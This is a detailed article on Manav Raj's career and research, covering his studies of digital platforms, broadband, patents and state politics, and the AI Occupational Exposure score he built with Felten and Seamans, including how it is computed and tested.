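# Manav Raj: Career and Research, from NYU Stern to Wharton

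## Education, appointments and field

Manav Raj is an assistant professor of management at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. He studies how firms compete when digital technology changes their markets. Much of this work concerns digital platforms, online services that connect sellers or creators with customers and set the terms on which they meet. His cases include restaurants on delivery apps and musicians on Spotify.

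Outside management research, Raj is known mostly for his work on AI and jobs. With the computer scientist Edward Felten and Robert Seamans of New York University's Stern School of Business, he built the AI Occupational Exposure score, or AIOE, which ranks US occupations by how closely the abilities they use relate to what AI can do. A high score does not imply that AI will replace workers or that it will help them. In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the three published a paper applying their method to language models. Raj's curriculum vitae, updated in January 2026, lists coverage of the paper in the *New York Times*, CNBC, *Fortune*, Vox and five other outlets (Raj, 2026).

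### From Dartmouth to Wharton

Raj graduated from Dartmouth College in 2015 with a bachelor's degree in economics and a minor in public policy. As a student, he interned in the US Treasury's office for small business, community development and housing policy, and at the financial firms J.P. Morgan Chase and Dimensional Fund Advisors. From autumn 2015 to spring 2017 he worked as an analyst at Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy. He was based in its Boston office, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine site.

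He then entered the doctoral programme in management and organizations at NYU Stern, specialising in strategy. An earlier curriculum vitae by Raj (2024) lists a doctoral fellowship from the school for 2017 to 2021. He received an M.Phil., an intermediate degree, in 2021 and a Ph.D. in 2023.

His Wharton appointment dates from 2022, before the formal date of his doctorate. ProMarket's *Manav Raj*, an author page from his student years, gave May 2022 as his planned graduation date, and the placement list on NYU Stern's *Our Alumni* puts him in the class of 2022 with Wharton as his first post. Most likely, he finished the work in time for the job and the university dated the degree to the following year.

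He has held the same post since. His curriculum vitae of January 2026, his department's roster (the Wharton School's *Faculty List*) and his Wharton profile page (*Manav Raj*) all list him as an assistant professor. In American universities, an assistant professor on the standing faculty has usually not yet come up for tenure.

### The dissertation and the AI papers

Raj's dissertation is titled "Competition in Platform Ecosystems and Digital Markets". Deepak Hegde and Rob Seamans co-chaired the committee, and J.P. Eggers and Arun Sundararajan were its other members. All four have written papers with Raj: Hegde on patents, Eggers on delivery platforms and on what managers pay attention to, Sundararajan on Uber Eats, and Seamans on AI.

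*Competition in Platform Ecosystems and Digital Markets*, Raj's doctoral dissertation, consists of three essays. It starts from a puzzle about sellers who share a platform. When one expands, it may take customers from the others, but it may also bring new customers to the platform, some of whom go on to buy from the other sellers. The first essay uses daily data on the top 10,000 artists on Spotify to examine when the second effect outweighs the first. The other two are about restaurants. One examines how the arrival of delivery platforms affected their survival, and the other examines how a platform can serve as a substitute sales channel in a crisis. The Spotify and delivery essays became journal articles in 2024 and 2025, respectively. By mid-2024, *Management Science*, a leading journal, had asked for a revision of the crisis essay, on Uber Eats, but Raj lists it among dormant manuscripts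 in his 2026 curriculum vitae.

Raj's work on AI and occupations began before his platform papers and continued alongside them. In 2018, about a year after Raj started his doctorate and more than four years before ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans published "A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities", a short paper in the proceedings of the American Economic Association. In 2019, Raj and Seamans published a primer on AI and robotics for researchers who study organisations, an annotated bibliography on automation, and a book chapter on the need for firm-level data on AI. A fuller measure of occupations' exposure to AI followed in 2021.

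Seamans co-chaired Raj's dissertation and co-authored the exposure papers. The dissertation compares firms that depend on the same platform, while the exposure papers compare occupations. Raj's training and most of his journal articles are in strategy, though a reader who knows only the exposure scores could easily take him for a labour economist.

### Strategic management as a field

Strategic management is the study of why some firms do better than others and what their managers can do about it. Researchers in the field study which markets a firm enters, what it makes itself and what it buys, and how it responds to a rival or a new technology. They borrow heavily from economics but tend to ask different questions. An economist studying food delivery apps might ask whether diners and restaurants, taken together, are better off, while a strategy researcher is more likely to ask which restaurants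 survive the change and which of their earlier choices helped them.

Researchers in the field also distinguish creating value from capturing it. A restaurant that joins a delivery app may create more value by serving more people and pleasing them. If the app's fees absorb the extra revenue, the restaurant captures none of that added value. Much research on platforms examines this gap, since the platform's owner sets the fees and decides which businesses customers see first.

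The field's main association is the Strategic Management Society, which began with a meeting in London in 1981. It had 2,971 members in 73 countries and twelve interest groups, on subjects from competitive strategy to human capital, according to its *2020 Annual Report* (2020). The best known of its three journals, the *Strategic Management Journal*, received 1,168 original submissions in 2019 and accepted 97 papers, according to the society's *2019 Annual Report* (2019). Raj published four articles there between 2021 and 2025, including the paper that introduced the AIOE. That paper therefore first reached readers as a tool for scholars of firms, though it later found a much wider audience.

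In his 2026 curriculum vitae, Raj describes his main subject as competition among "firms embedded in, but not controlling, digital technologies" that stand between them and their customers, workers and markets, as a delivery app does for a restaurant. He also mentions a smaller line of work on how institutions shape innovation and economic opportunity, which includes his studies of patent examination and state legislatures. His description of his main subject has narrowed since July 2024, when he gave it as technological change in general, with a focus on "digital innovation, platforms, and artificial intelligence." The 2026 description does not mention AI by name, though several of his current papers are about it.

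### Grants, prizes, teaching and service

Raj received his grants as a doctoral student. The largest was $27,200 from the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship. His dissertation grant from the Strategy Research Foundation, the funding arm of the Strategic Management Society, is probably the best indication of his standing among other students. In 2019, its reviewers considered 47 proposals from 35 institutions and funded 12, at up to $10,000 each. Raj's proposal was titled "Performance, Strategy, and Competition in Platform Ecosystems".

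| Year | Grant or prize | Work or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Strategy Research Foundation grant, $10,000 | Dissertation |
| 2019 | NYU Stern Center for Global Economy and Business grant, $2,500 | Doctoral research |
| 2020 | Kauffman Foundation Knowledge Challenge grant, $27,200 | Doctoral research |
| 2020 | Ph.D. Paper Prize, Strategic Management Society conference | Spotify paper |
| 2021 | Best Paper Award, Wharton Innovation Doctoral Symposium | Spotify paper |
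| 2021 | NYU Stern Fubon Center fellowship, $5,000 | Doctoral research |
| 2021 | Microsoft fellowship on the future of work, $1,000 | Doctoral research |
| 2022 | Harold W. MacDowell Prize, NYU Stern | Scholarship as a doctoral student |
| 2023 | Finalist, best dissertation in technology and innovation management, Academy of Management | Dissertation |
| 2025 | Platform Leaders Academic Award | Spotify paper |
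| 2025 | Best Paper Award, Munich Summer Institute | Paper with Khwan Kim on digitisation and novelty in books |

Three of these prizes are for the Spotify study. Its title at the 2020 conference was "Friends in High Places", and it is one of five papers that the Strategic Management Society lists under that year's Ph.D. Paper Prize. It appeared in 2024 as "More is (Sometimes) Merrier". Its 2025 award is for platform research that connects well with practice. Raj's curriculum vitae lists no prizes for the exposure papers, which brought him most of his press coverage.

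At Wharton he has taught technology strategy every autumn since 2022, in one course for MBA students and another for undergraduates. The MBA course uses cases, a simulation and readings to examine how new and established firms compete through innovation. The school also lists a doctoral seminar on technology and innovation strategy among his courses. He won its Teaching Excellence Award for the academic years from 2022 to 2024.

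Raj sits on the editorial review boards of the *Strategic Management Journal* and *Strategy Science*. He has served on the doctoral committees of Khwan Kim, who finished at INSEAD in 2025, and Shun Yiu at Wharton (2026). Both are also his co-authors. Since 2024 he has helped to organise the Wharton Technology and Innovation Conference.

### The kinds of evidence in his work

Raj's papers draw on several kinds of evidence, and a result means something different depending on which kind supports it.

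An *index* is a number that researchers compute from other measures by a fixed rule. The AIOE, for example, combines descriptions of what each occupation requires with ratings of how closely AI applications relate to those requirements. An index can rank occupations, and anyone who accepts its inputs and rule can recompute it. However, a high score cannot show that anybody lost a job or gained a raise, and different inputs could change the ranking. Researchers therefore test an index against outside information before they rely on it.

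In an *observational study*, the researcher analyzes records of what happened and does not assign subjects to different conditions. Raj's work on Spotify and delivery platforms is mostly observational. Such records can cover thousands of real businesses over many years, which would be hard to do in an experiment, but telling causes apart is difficult. If restaurants close more often in cities where a delivery app has arrived, for example, the app may be responsible, or its company may have chosen fast-growing cities where rising rents were already closing restaurants. The researcher can compare each city with its own past and adjust for rents if the data include them, but cannot adjust for causes that were not recorded.

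A *natural experiment* is an observational study in which chance or an outside event decides who is affected, much as an experimenter would. For example, the US patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, and some examiners are slower than others. Startups with slow examiners should on average resemble those with fast examiners in everything except the wait, so researchers can reasonably attribute later differences between the two groups to the delay.

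Raj also uses a related technique, the *instrumental variable*, which is something that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. In his study of broadband and shops, he uses the slope of the land, which he links to how much broadband an area had. In an invented example, steep areas have 10 percentage points less broadband coverage than flat ones, and 1 point more of their shops close. Dividing 1 by 10 gives an estimate that each point of coverage lowers closures by 0.1 points. The estimate is valid only if slope affects shops through broadband alone. If steep areas also have worse roads, and bad roads close shops, the estimate is wrong. The data cannot fully test this assumption, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible.

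An experiment removes much of this doubt because the researcher assigns people to conditions at random. In a *preregistered experiment*, the researcher also files the design and planned analysis before collecting any data. Without a filed plan, a researcher could test twenty comparisons where no real effect exists, find about one "effect" by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and report only that one. The plan lets readers see which comparison was intended. Raj, Justin Berg and Seamans ran 16 such experiments on how people rate creative writing when they believe that AI helped produce it. Experiments can be less realistic, however, because rating a text for a study is not the same as choosing a book to buy.

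Raj's January 2026 curriculum vitae lists ten refereed articles and six *working papers*, which are papers circulated before a journal has accepted them. Their figures and conclusions may change during review. Raj lists the 2023 paper on ChatGPT and occupations in a separate group of dormant manuscripts, along with the Uber Eats study, so his most widely reported paper had not appeared in a journal by then. The 2021 article that introduced the AIOE had been published in a journal, and a short policy piece by the same three authors on generative AI and labour appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024.

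## Studies of platforms, patents and politics from existing records

In his dissertation, Raj studied whether one seller's expansion helps or hurts the others on a platform. The answer depends on which of two effects is larger. One is *substitution*, in which a listener who spends a free hour on a new album does not spend it on anyone else's. The other is a *demand spillover*, in which the album draws people to the platform who would not have come that day. Because they can easily look at other sellers and the platform recommends a few, some of these visitors then play or buy something they did not come for.

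A new album by one act can raise or lower another artist's plays. In an invented example, an artist gets 1,000 plays a day. A star's new album takes away 50 of them but brings 5,000 extra people to the app, and 2 per cent of these play the artist once. The artist loses 50 plays and gains 100, so the day's total rises to 1,050. A minor act's album takes away only 20 plays but brings just 500 extra people. At the same rate, the artist gains 10 plays, and the total falls to 990.

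### Sellers who share a platform

Raj found this pattern in the dissertation's Spotify essay. On average, artists in the top 10,000 did better when a peer expanded. The benefit came from popular peers. When less popular peers expanded, the spillover was too small to outweigh substitution.

The published article, *More is (sometimes) merrier* (Raj, 2024), also found that a peer's album helped an artist more when Spotify's recommendations connected the two, and when the artist reached listeners who did not already know the music. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Digital Platforms Like Spotify Turn Rivals Into Allies*, spillovers are larger when Spotify sends listeners from the artist with the new album to the related artist. The practical advice for a lesser-known musician is to release an album at the same time as a star.

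Neither the release dates nor the recommendations were random, however. Labels may favour weeks when people listen more anyway, which would raise many artists' plays together without any spillover. Spotify tends to connect artists whose audiences overlap, and some of those listeners would have found the second artist without a recommendation. The sample also leaves out musicians below the top 10,000, who have the most to gain from discovery but may rarely appear in recommendations.

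"Kindle's Shadow", a prize-winning working paper on books by Raj and Khwan Kim, links digitisation to less novelty. By January 2026, *Administrative Science Quarterly* had asked for a revision.

A new customer on a delivery app may be worth much less to the seller, because the platform takes a share of each order. In *When delivery comes to town*, which grew out of the dissertation's second essay, Raj and Eggers (2025) studied US restaurants from 2012 to 2018. They used credit-card data to measure the spread of four delivery platforms across 924 metropolitan areas, and matched this to records of more than 750,000 restaurants, according to their summary of the same name on Platform Papers, a blog on platform research.

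As the platforms spread, more restaurants closed, and new openings did not make up for them. Business became concentrated in fewer restaurants. Total restaurant revenue did not rise, even though customers may have been ordering more. Raj and Eggers think the platforms most plausibly kept the difference, though restaurants' revenue alone cannot confirm that.

They offer two explanations for the closures. An app shows diners restaurants from well beyond their neighbourhood, so each restaurant faces more rivals. The app also charges restaurants a commission of 15 to 30 per cent. On a $20 order, a 25 per cent commission leaves $15, so a restaurant that spends $14 on food and labour makes a dollar and one that spends $16 loses a dollar. Closures rose most where restaurants were densely packed and among restaurants with low revenue per employee, which fits both explanations. Inefficient restaurants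 suffered even in areas with few competitors, where commissions are the more likely cause. They describe this evidence as "speculative" in the article's abstract.

Bars and clubs, where customers go for an evening out as much as for food, suffered less than quick-service restaurants. Younger restaurants fared worse than established ones, Eggers said in a statement published by NYU Stern.

Raj said in Wharton Magazine's *Are Food Delivery Apps Hurting Restaurants?* that the research "demonstrates" that the platforms' arrival "significantly increases the likelihood of restaurants closing their doors". The summary in Platform Papers uses weaker wording in places, where the spread of platforms is "associated with" more closures. The weaker wording suits the study's design better, because delivery companies chose which cities to enter and when. The differences among restaurants still give the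 causal reading some support, since rising rents, for example, should have hurt bars as well as takeaways.

### Shops and the arrival of broadband

Broadband also made businesses easier to find, but no single company controlled access to customers or took a commission on every sale. In *Online Information and Offline Competition*, Raj (2025) examined how broadband affected physical shops in the United States between 1999 and 2008. (His curriculum vitae lists the paper as "Online Information and Offline Performance".) Online sales were under 1 per cent of US retail sales in 1999 and only 3.6 per cent at the end of 2008. He argues that broadband mattered to shops in those years mainly because it changed how customers found them.

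The study covers nearly 1.1 million shops selling general merchandise, clothing or furniture. Raj measured broadband by the number of providers in each zip code and recorded whether each shop closed. On average, 6.9 per cent of shops closed each year. In an ordinary regression with full controls, each additional provider was associated with a 0.04 percentage point lower chance that a shop would close that year. That comparison is unreliable because providers prefer prosperous, busy areas, which differ from others in ways that also affect shops.

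Raj therefore used the slope of the land as his instrument. Steep ground is expensive to wire, so the number of providers grew more slowly there. He compared each zip code with itself over time, so a constant disadvantage of hilly areas, such as bad roads, would not bias the estimate. The estimate could still be biased if hilly areas were changing in other ways during the decade, such as falling behind economically.

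With the instrument, each additional provider lowered the chance of closing by 1.2 percentage points, about 17 per cent of the average rate and 30 times the ordinary estimate. Raj gives two possible reasons for the gap. Providers may have entered competitive markets where more shops close anyway, which would hide some of broadband's benefit in the ordinary regression. The instrument also measures the effect only in places where terrain influenced the spread of broadband. Large cities would have had broadband early whatever the terrain, and another provider probably mattered less there.

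Raj found no significant link between slope and closures from 1990 to 1998, before broadband was common, which is good evidence that hilly areas did not have a long-standing disadvantage. But the estimate doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.2 points, when he added local controls, mainly because of the one for the number of nearby shops. Slope may therefore affect closures through the density of shops as well as through broadband, which Raj acknowledges he cannot rule out. The direction of the estimate is more certain than its size, because it stayed negative in several other versions of the instrumental analysis.

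The average includes large differences among shops. The figures below come from the ordinary regression, and separate instrumental estimates for each group agree in direction.

| Type of shop | Change in chance of closing with one more provider |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4% lower |
| Small chain | 0.6% higher |
| Large chain | 2.2% higher |
| Two years old | 2.1% lower |
| Eleven years old | 0.6% higher |
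| Urban | 1.8% lower |
| Outside urban areas | 0.7% higher |

Young and independent shops, which few people knew, gained from being easier to find, while well-known chains lost part of their advantage. Raj inferred this explanation from which shops benefited, because he had no data on customers' searches. As broadband spread, more independent shops opened and fewer chain stores did.

Young restaurants did badly as delivery apps spread, but young shops did well as broadband spread. Commissions are one obvious difference between the two cases. Raj suggests that another is that diners cannot judge a meal before eating it, so people who see many unfamiliar restaurants may choose one they already trust. He doubts that the broadband results apply to restaurants, or to platforms that decide which businesses customers see.

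### Slow patents and broad patents

The US patent office assigns examiners in a way that is much closer to random than the slope of the land is. Each application goes to a group that specialises in its technology, and some groups choose the examiner by the last digit of the application's serial number. An earlier study by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, *What is a Patent Worth?*, used this to measure the value of getting a patent at all. Startups that were assigned a lenient examiner and won a patent had 55 per cent higher employment growth five years later.

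In *Quick or Broad Patents?*, Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj (2021) studied how quickly patents arrived and how much they covered for 22,001 US startups whose first application succeeded. They measured breadth by the number of *independent claims*, the statements in a patent that define the invention without relying on other claims. As instruments, they used the number of claims the examiner had usually allowed in the past and the time the examiner had usually taken to reach a first decision. Within the same field and year, a fairly slow examiner took 6.4 months longer than a fairly fast one.

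The authors found no sign that better startups drew faster examiners. A startup's size, age and earlier growth did not predict which kind of examiner it drew. Neither did approval of the same invention by the European or Japanese patent office, an independent sign of quality. However, the measure of delay also includes the time an application waited before it reached an examiner, which falls outside the lottery because it does not reflect the examiner's habits.

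A one-year delay in granting a patent cut a startup's employment growth over the next five years by 12.8 percentage points and its sales growth by 20.4 points. The average startup in the sample increased employment by 21.1 per cent and sales by 44.4 per cent over that period, so these losses are large. For the median startup, with eight employees, the delay reduced sales by $487,200 over five years. The delay also halved the chance of a stock-market listing and reduced later patent applications by 8.4 per cent, probably because a startup can seldom enforce its rights before the grant, which gives competitors time to enter.

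Broader patents had no clear effect on growth across all startups. Among those that survived as independent firms, each additional claim increased growth. That comparison is weaker than the rest because broader patents also slightly lowered the survival rate, perhaps by making startups attractive to buyers. Survivors with broad patents may therefore differ from those with narrow ones, even though examiners were assigned almost at random. Broader patents also led to more invention, with each additional claim raising the number of later patents by 5.9 per cent.

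The effects on rivals are perhaps the most useful result for policy. Each additional claim reduced the sales growth of other startups in the same narrow field by 6.7 percentage points over five years. A patent that came a year sooner raised sales growth in the field by 5.7 points and rivals' patent applications by 16.1 per cent. Hegde and colleagues suggest that an early decision lets rivals see what the patent covers, so they can invest without fear of infringing it. Faster decisions could therefore help both inventors and their competitors, while allowing more claims would help inventors at their competitors' expense.

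### Close legislatures and young firms

Raj argues that an evenly divided state legislature, like bad luck in the patent office, can hold a startup back. When a party has a majority of one or two, it needs every vote, and each member can ask for something in return for support. A subsidy for a well-known local employer is a popular request. Most startups lack the contacts that established companies can use to request one. Raj interviewed legislators and their aides, and one described influence as "a very relationship-driven model".

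Raj (2021) found in *A house divided* that more young firms failed in states where the parties were closely matched. In a ProMarket article, he adds that these states gave more subsidies to established firms but no more to startups. The journalist Garofalo, in *Corporate Handout Politicking Kills Small Businesses*, reports that the study also found that subsidies rose with businesses' political donations.

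An ordinary regression cannot separate the effects of politics from those of the economy here. In a recession, the ruling party may lose seats, leaving the legislature evenly divided, and young firms may close. Even divisions and firm closures would then occur together even if legislators had done nothing. Raj therefore also used an instrumental variable, which must affect young firms only by changing how evenly the parties divide the seats. A recession would fail that test because it closes firms directly. An event that put a different party in power would also fail if that party then changed business taxes.

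Raj attributes part of the link to the subsidies. Even a perfect instrument for party competition would not prove this, because the subsidies were not random. States may offer them to large employers when the local economy is weak, and young firms fail more often then anyway.

Party competition can also have benefits. In *Life, Literacy, and the Pursuit of Prosperity*, the political scientists Gamm and Kousser studied the 50 states from 1880 to 2010 and found that those with more party competition spent more on education, health and transport, which led to longer lives and fewer infant deaths. This is compatible with Raj's result, since a legislature can fund schools and subsidise large employers in the same budget. Raj also cites research in which closer mayoral races led to looser rules and more competition in ridesharing. He recommends avoiding subsidies aimed at particular firms or industries.

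### Comparing the five designs

The patent study provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because the patent office's procedures come close to random assignment. Its results on later patents are more reliable than those on sales and jobs, because the patent figures come from official records, while the sales and jobs figures come from a commercial database that fills some gaps with estimates. Hegde and colleagues report that their results hold up despite this. In the broadband study, however, Raj considered the same database's sales and jobs figures too unreliable for small businesses, so he used closures as his main outcome.

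The broadband study comes second because its instrument, hilly terrain, existed long before broadband, so no provider or shopkeeper could influence it, and Raj could test it on the years before broadband spread. The legislature study is harder to defend because voters respond to the same economic conditions that determine whether young firms survive, and few things change an election result without also affecting the economy.

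Record labels chose the release dates in the Spotify study, and delivery companies chose which cities to enter and when, so the timing in both studies was set by people with a stake in the outcome. The Spotify evidence is probably easier to interpret because an album comes out on a known day, and if a related artist's plays jump the next morning, there are few other explanations. Delivery apps spread over several years, while rents, wages and tastes were also changing.

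## Measuring which occupations are exposed to AI

Raj developed the exposure scores with Seamans, his dissertation co-chair, and Felten, who has posts in computer science and public policy at Princeton. They started from job descriptions and worked out which jobs use abilities that AI applications relate to. In his platform and patent studies, Raj starts instead from an event at a firm, such as a closure or a slow patent.

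### The 2018 method and the 2019 results

In *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), the three first tried to measure AI's past effects by estimating which occupations' descriptions had changed most because of progress in AI between 2010 and 2015. A December 2017 draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, gives the steps in more detail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, was tracking results in 16 categories of AI, such as image recognition. The three calculated how fast performance had improved in each category, and entered zero where the foundation had little or no data. They then relied on their own judgement and several computer science doctoral students to link the categories to the 52 human abilities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.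 They called the result "rudimentary" and planned to survey academic experts later.

To check the scores, they looked at which official job definitions the Bureau of Labor Statistics was due to update in 2018. If AI had changed an occupation, the bureau should have been more likely to rewrite its definition. In the draft, the correlation between the scores and the updates was 0.07, which is statistically significant but very weak. A strong correlation was unlikely because jobs change for many reasons besides AI, but the check still provides little support for the scores.

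Raj and his coauthors also compared the scores with pay and employment. Their findings on both differ between two versions of the work, a 2019 conference abstract that Raj lists on his Wharton School page and the September 2019 working paper, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Version | Wages in affected occupations | Employment in affected occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2017 | Lower | No significant link |
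| Conference abstract, 2019 | May decline | May grow |
| Working paper, September 2019 | Small rise | No change |

The results are so unstable that the average effect is best treated as unknown. Both 2019 versions do, however, report that employment grew in high-income occupations that AI affected. The working paper also links the rise in wages mainly to occupations that require more software skills. Based on these two findings, the authors suggested that AI could widen inequality.

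### How the AIOE is calculated

For the AIOE, the authors stopped trying to measure past progress. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, instead ask how closely each occupation relates to AI applications that were already well developed. They chose ten:

- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
- image recognition, image generation and answering questions about images
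- reading comprehension, language modelling and translation
- speech recognition and the recognition of instrumental music.

Raj and his coauthors surveyed about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers rather than academic experts, according to *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025). Mechanical Turk is an Amazon site that pays people for small online tasks. The workers judged how each application relates to each O*NET ability, and the researchers used their answers to calculate a relatedness score between 0 and 1 for each of the 520 pairs. An ability's exposure, A_j, is the sum of its ten scores and can range from 0 to 10.

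The score for occupation k is a weighted average of these exposures:

AIOE_k = Σ(A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ(L_jk × I_jk)

L_jk is the prevalence of ability j in the occupation, which O*NET rates up to 7, and I_jk is its importance, rated up to 5. The authors divide each rating by its maximum so the two count equally.

For chief executives, O*NET gives oral comprehension an importance of 4.5 and a prevalence of 4.88. These become 0.90 and 0.70, and their product, 0.63, is the ability's weight. Oral expression also has a weight of 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0, so its weight is 0.

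In an invented example, A_j is 7 for oral comprehension, 5 for oral expression and 2 for static strength. If chief executives used only the two oral abilities, each with a weight of 0.63, the numerator would be 7 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.63 = 7.56, the denominator would be 1.26, and the score would be 6.0. If a warehouse supervisor's job had the same oral weights plus a weight of 0.6 for static strength, the numerator would rise to 8.76 and the denominator to 1.86, so the score would fall to 4.7.

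Without the division, the supervisor would look more exposed than the executive just because the supervisor uses more abilities. Surgeons likewise ranked above physicists on the undivided sum, with the third-highest exposure of all occupations to the physicists' fourth. Surgeons need a wide range of physical and sensory abilities as well as cognitive ones, while physicists rely mostly on cognitive abilities. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, close to the average.

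Finally, the authors merged O*NET's 832 detailed occupations into 774 and rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative AIOE therefore means below-average exposure.

Raj and his coauthors average the AIOE across each industry's workforce to get an industry score, then average those scores across each county's employment to get a county score. Securities trading and accounting have the highest industry scores, and support services for crop production have the lowest. Urban counties are generally more exposed than rural ones, though Iowa, a mostly rural state, has several counties with high scores.

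### Checking the scores

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries top the 2021 ranking, and dancers come last. Cognitive abilities explain most of the difference, but sensory ones matter too. Although accountants and mathematical technicians rely equally on cognitive abilities, accountants are at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th. The other abilities accountants use are nearly all sensory, such as speech perception, and the raters linked sensory abilities to AI more closely than physical ones.

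Felten and colleagues also tested the scores statistically. The links between applications and abilities stayed much the same when they used only raters with graduate degrees, or only those with computer science or engineering degrees. The occupation scores changed little when they used different sets of applications, or when O*NET revised its job descriptions. These tests show that the scores are stable, but not that they are accurate. A comparison with job advertisements is more informative because it uses outside data. Occupations with higher scores made more use of AI skills. However, some of those advertisements may have been for jobs building AI systems, rather than for existing jobs changed by AI.

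Critics still often object to the use of online workers as raters. Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues argue in *Follow the money* (2026) that both expert and crowd-sourced judgements may be subjective and hard to reproduce. The test on raters with technical degrees partly answers the objection, since it suggests that better-informed raters would have given similar answers. But it cannot show that anyone at the time knew what AI would soon be able to do. The article appeared in May 2021, so the raters gave their answers at least 18 months before the release of ChatGPT.

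### The ChatGPT version

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (March 2023), Felten, Raj and Seamans adapted the AIOE to language models without running a new survey. They gave each application a weight before adding up the relatedness scores. The 2021 version had in effect given all ten applications a weight of 1, and the new version kept that weight for language modelling and set the other nine to 0.

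Telemarketers ranked first, followed by university and college teachers of English, foreign languages and history. In total, university and college teachers held 14 of the top 20 places, compared with one in the original ranking. Legal services became the most exposed industry, ahead of securities trading. Across the 708 occupations with wage data, better-paid occupations tended to have higher exposure scores.

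The new scores correlate almost perfectly with the original ones (0.979), but many occupations near the top changed rank considerably, and only four are in the top 20 on both lists.

| Occupation | Rank in 2021 | Rank for language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic counsellors | 1 | 42 |
| Financial examiners | 2 | 74 |
| Actuaries | 3 | 132 |
| Judges | 6 | 17 |
| Accountants and auditors | 8 | 128 |
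| History teachers (university and college) | 16 | 4 |
| Telemarketers | Below 20 | 1 |

Both things can be true because the correlation mostly reflects the large gap between office work and manual work, which hardly changed. Scores among office jobs are so close together that a small change can move an occupation a hundred places. Only 0.73 points separate telemarketers from actuaries in the new ranking. It is therefore much safer to claim that office workers are more exposed than roofers than to compare one office job with another, as readers of "top 20" lists are encouraged to do.

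The high correlation is reassuring because researchers who used the 2021 scores would have got similar results with the new ones. It also suggests that the method cannot easily distinguish between advances in AI. The raters linked every application most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities, so an advance in image recognition would probably produce much the same broad ranking as one in language.

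The new weights also added no information about ChatGPT. The raters had judged language modelling from a short definition, "the ability to model, predict, or mimic human language", which does not mention writing software. As a result, the 2023 list probably understates the exposure of computer programmers, who rank 180th, below clergy (46th) and hotel concierges (166th).

Felten and colleagues present the method's flexibility as an answer to the worry that scores go out of date. Anyone can change the weights or use a newer edition of O*NET. But the relatedness scores will reflect what people thought before ChatGPT until someone repeats the survey.

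### Exposure and replacement

The authors deliberately left open whether AI would replace workers or help them. They argue that a neutral score is more useful for finding out when each happens, because it does not assume the answer. In their example, telemarketing would get the same score whether software listened to a call and suggested what the telemarketer should say next or a bot made the call alone.

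Readers can easily assume that exposure to AI harms workers. NYU Stern introduced the 2023 results with the question "Which jobs are most susceptible to these new AI tools?", which makes exposure sound like a weakness. The think tank Heartland Forward went further in *Heartland Has Less to Fear from AI*, which used the occupation, industry and county scores to judge likely "dislocations". But a low score is weak evidence that a county has less to fear, because less exposed counties could miss out if AI mostly helps the workers it affects.

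### Tests against employment and actual use

Other researchers have used the scores to look for effects on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, used an early version of the scores and two other measures to identify employers whose work suited AI. Those employers advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, but the study found no effect on total employment or wages.

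Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for job losses after ChatGPT's release, using the AIOE as their main measure of exposure. They divided US occupations into five equal groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Highly exposed workers also did not leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations at higher rates. Four other exposure measures gave similar results, though two of them, which both use language models to rate tasks, showed unemployment among the most exposed workers rising 0.2 to 0.3 points more than among everyone else.

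This is reasonable evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment among exposed workers by early 2025, but weaker evidence against smaller effects. Exposed workers are better educated and better paid, so their unemployment might have risen less than other people's for reasons unrelated to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also point out that job losses could fall on less exposed workers. If AI lets a highly exposed manager take over the work of two less exposed assistants, the assistants lose their jobs but unemployment in the exposed group does not rise. AI use was also still limited. At the time, only about 9 per cent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services.

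A later tracker did find that unemployment insurance claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, or who worked in San Francisco or in technology, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*. The tracker's creators caution that other changes in the economy could explain the increase.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers and compared their use of generative AI with exposure scores. In 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. Various exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in use across workers. Part of the reason is that people who do very similar work differ in whether they use it. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. A score like the AIOE gives every accountant the same number,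 so it cannot explain why one accountant uses AI and another does not.

Fenoaltea and colleagues tried to get closer to real use by counting AI startups. They had a language model compare O*NET's job descriptions with the products of startups funded by the investor Y Combinator, and scored each occupation by the number of matches. Manual jobs scored low on this index and the AIOE, but startup scores varied widely among jobs with a high AIOE. Lawyers and database administrators use similar abilities and have almost the same AIOE, but the startup index, which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.8 for database administrators and 0.05 for lawyers. The researchers think ethical concerns and the consequences of mistakes keep startups away from the core work of lawyers, judges and surgeons.

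Their index would miss a lawyer's use of a general chatbot to draft a contract, because no startup designed the chatbot for lawyers. They also say that the index does not measure current adoption. The comparison still shows how much the AIOE leaves out by looking only at abilities, since two jobs can use the same abilities and carry very different consequences when something goes wrong.

### Policy views

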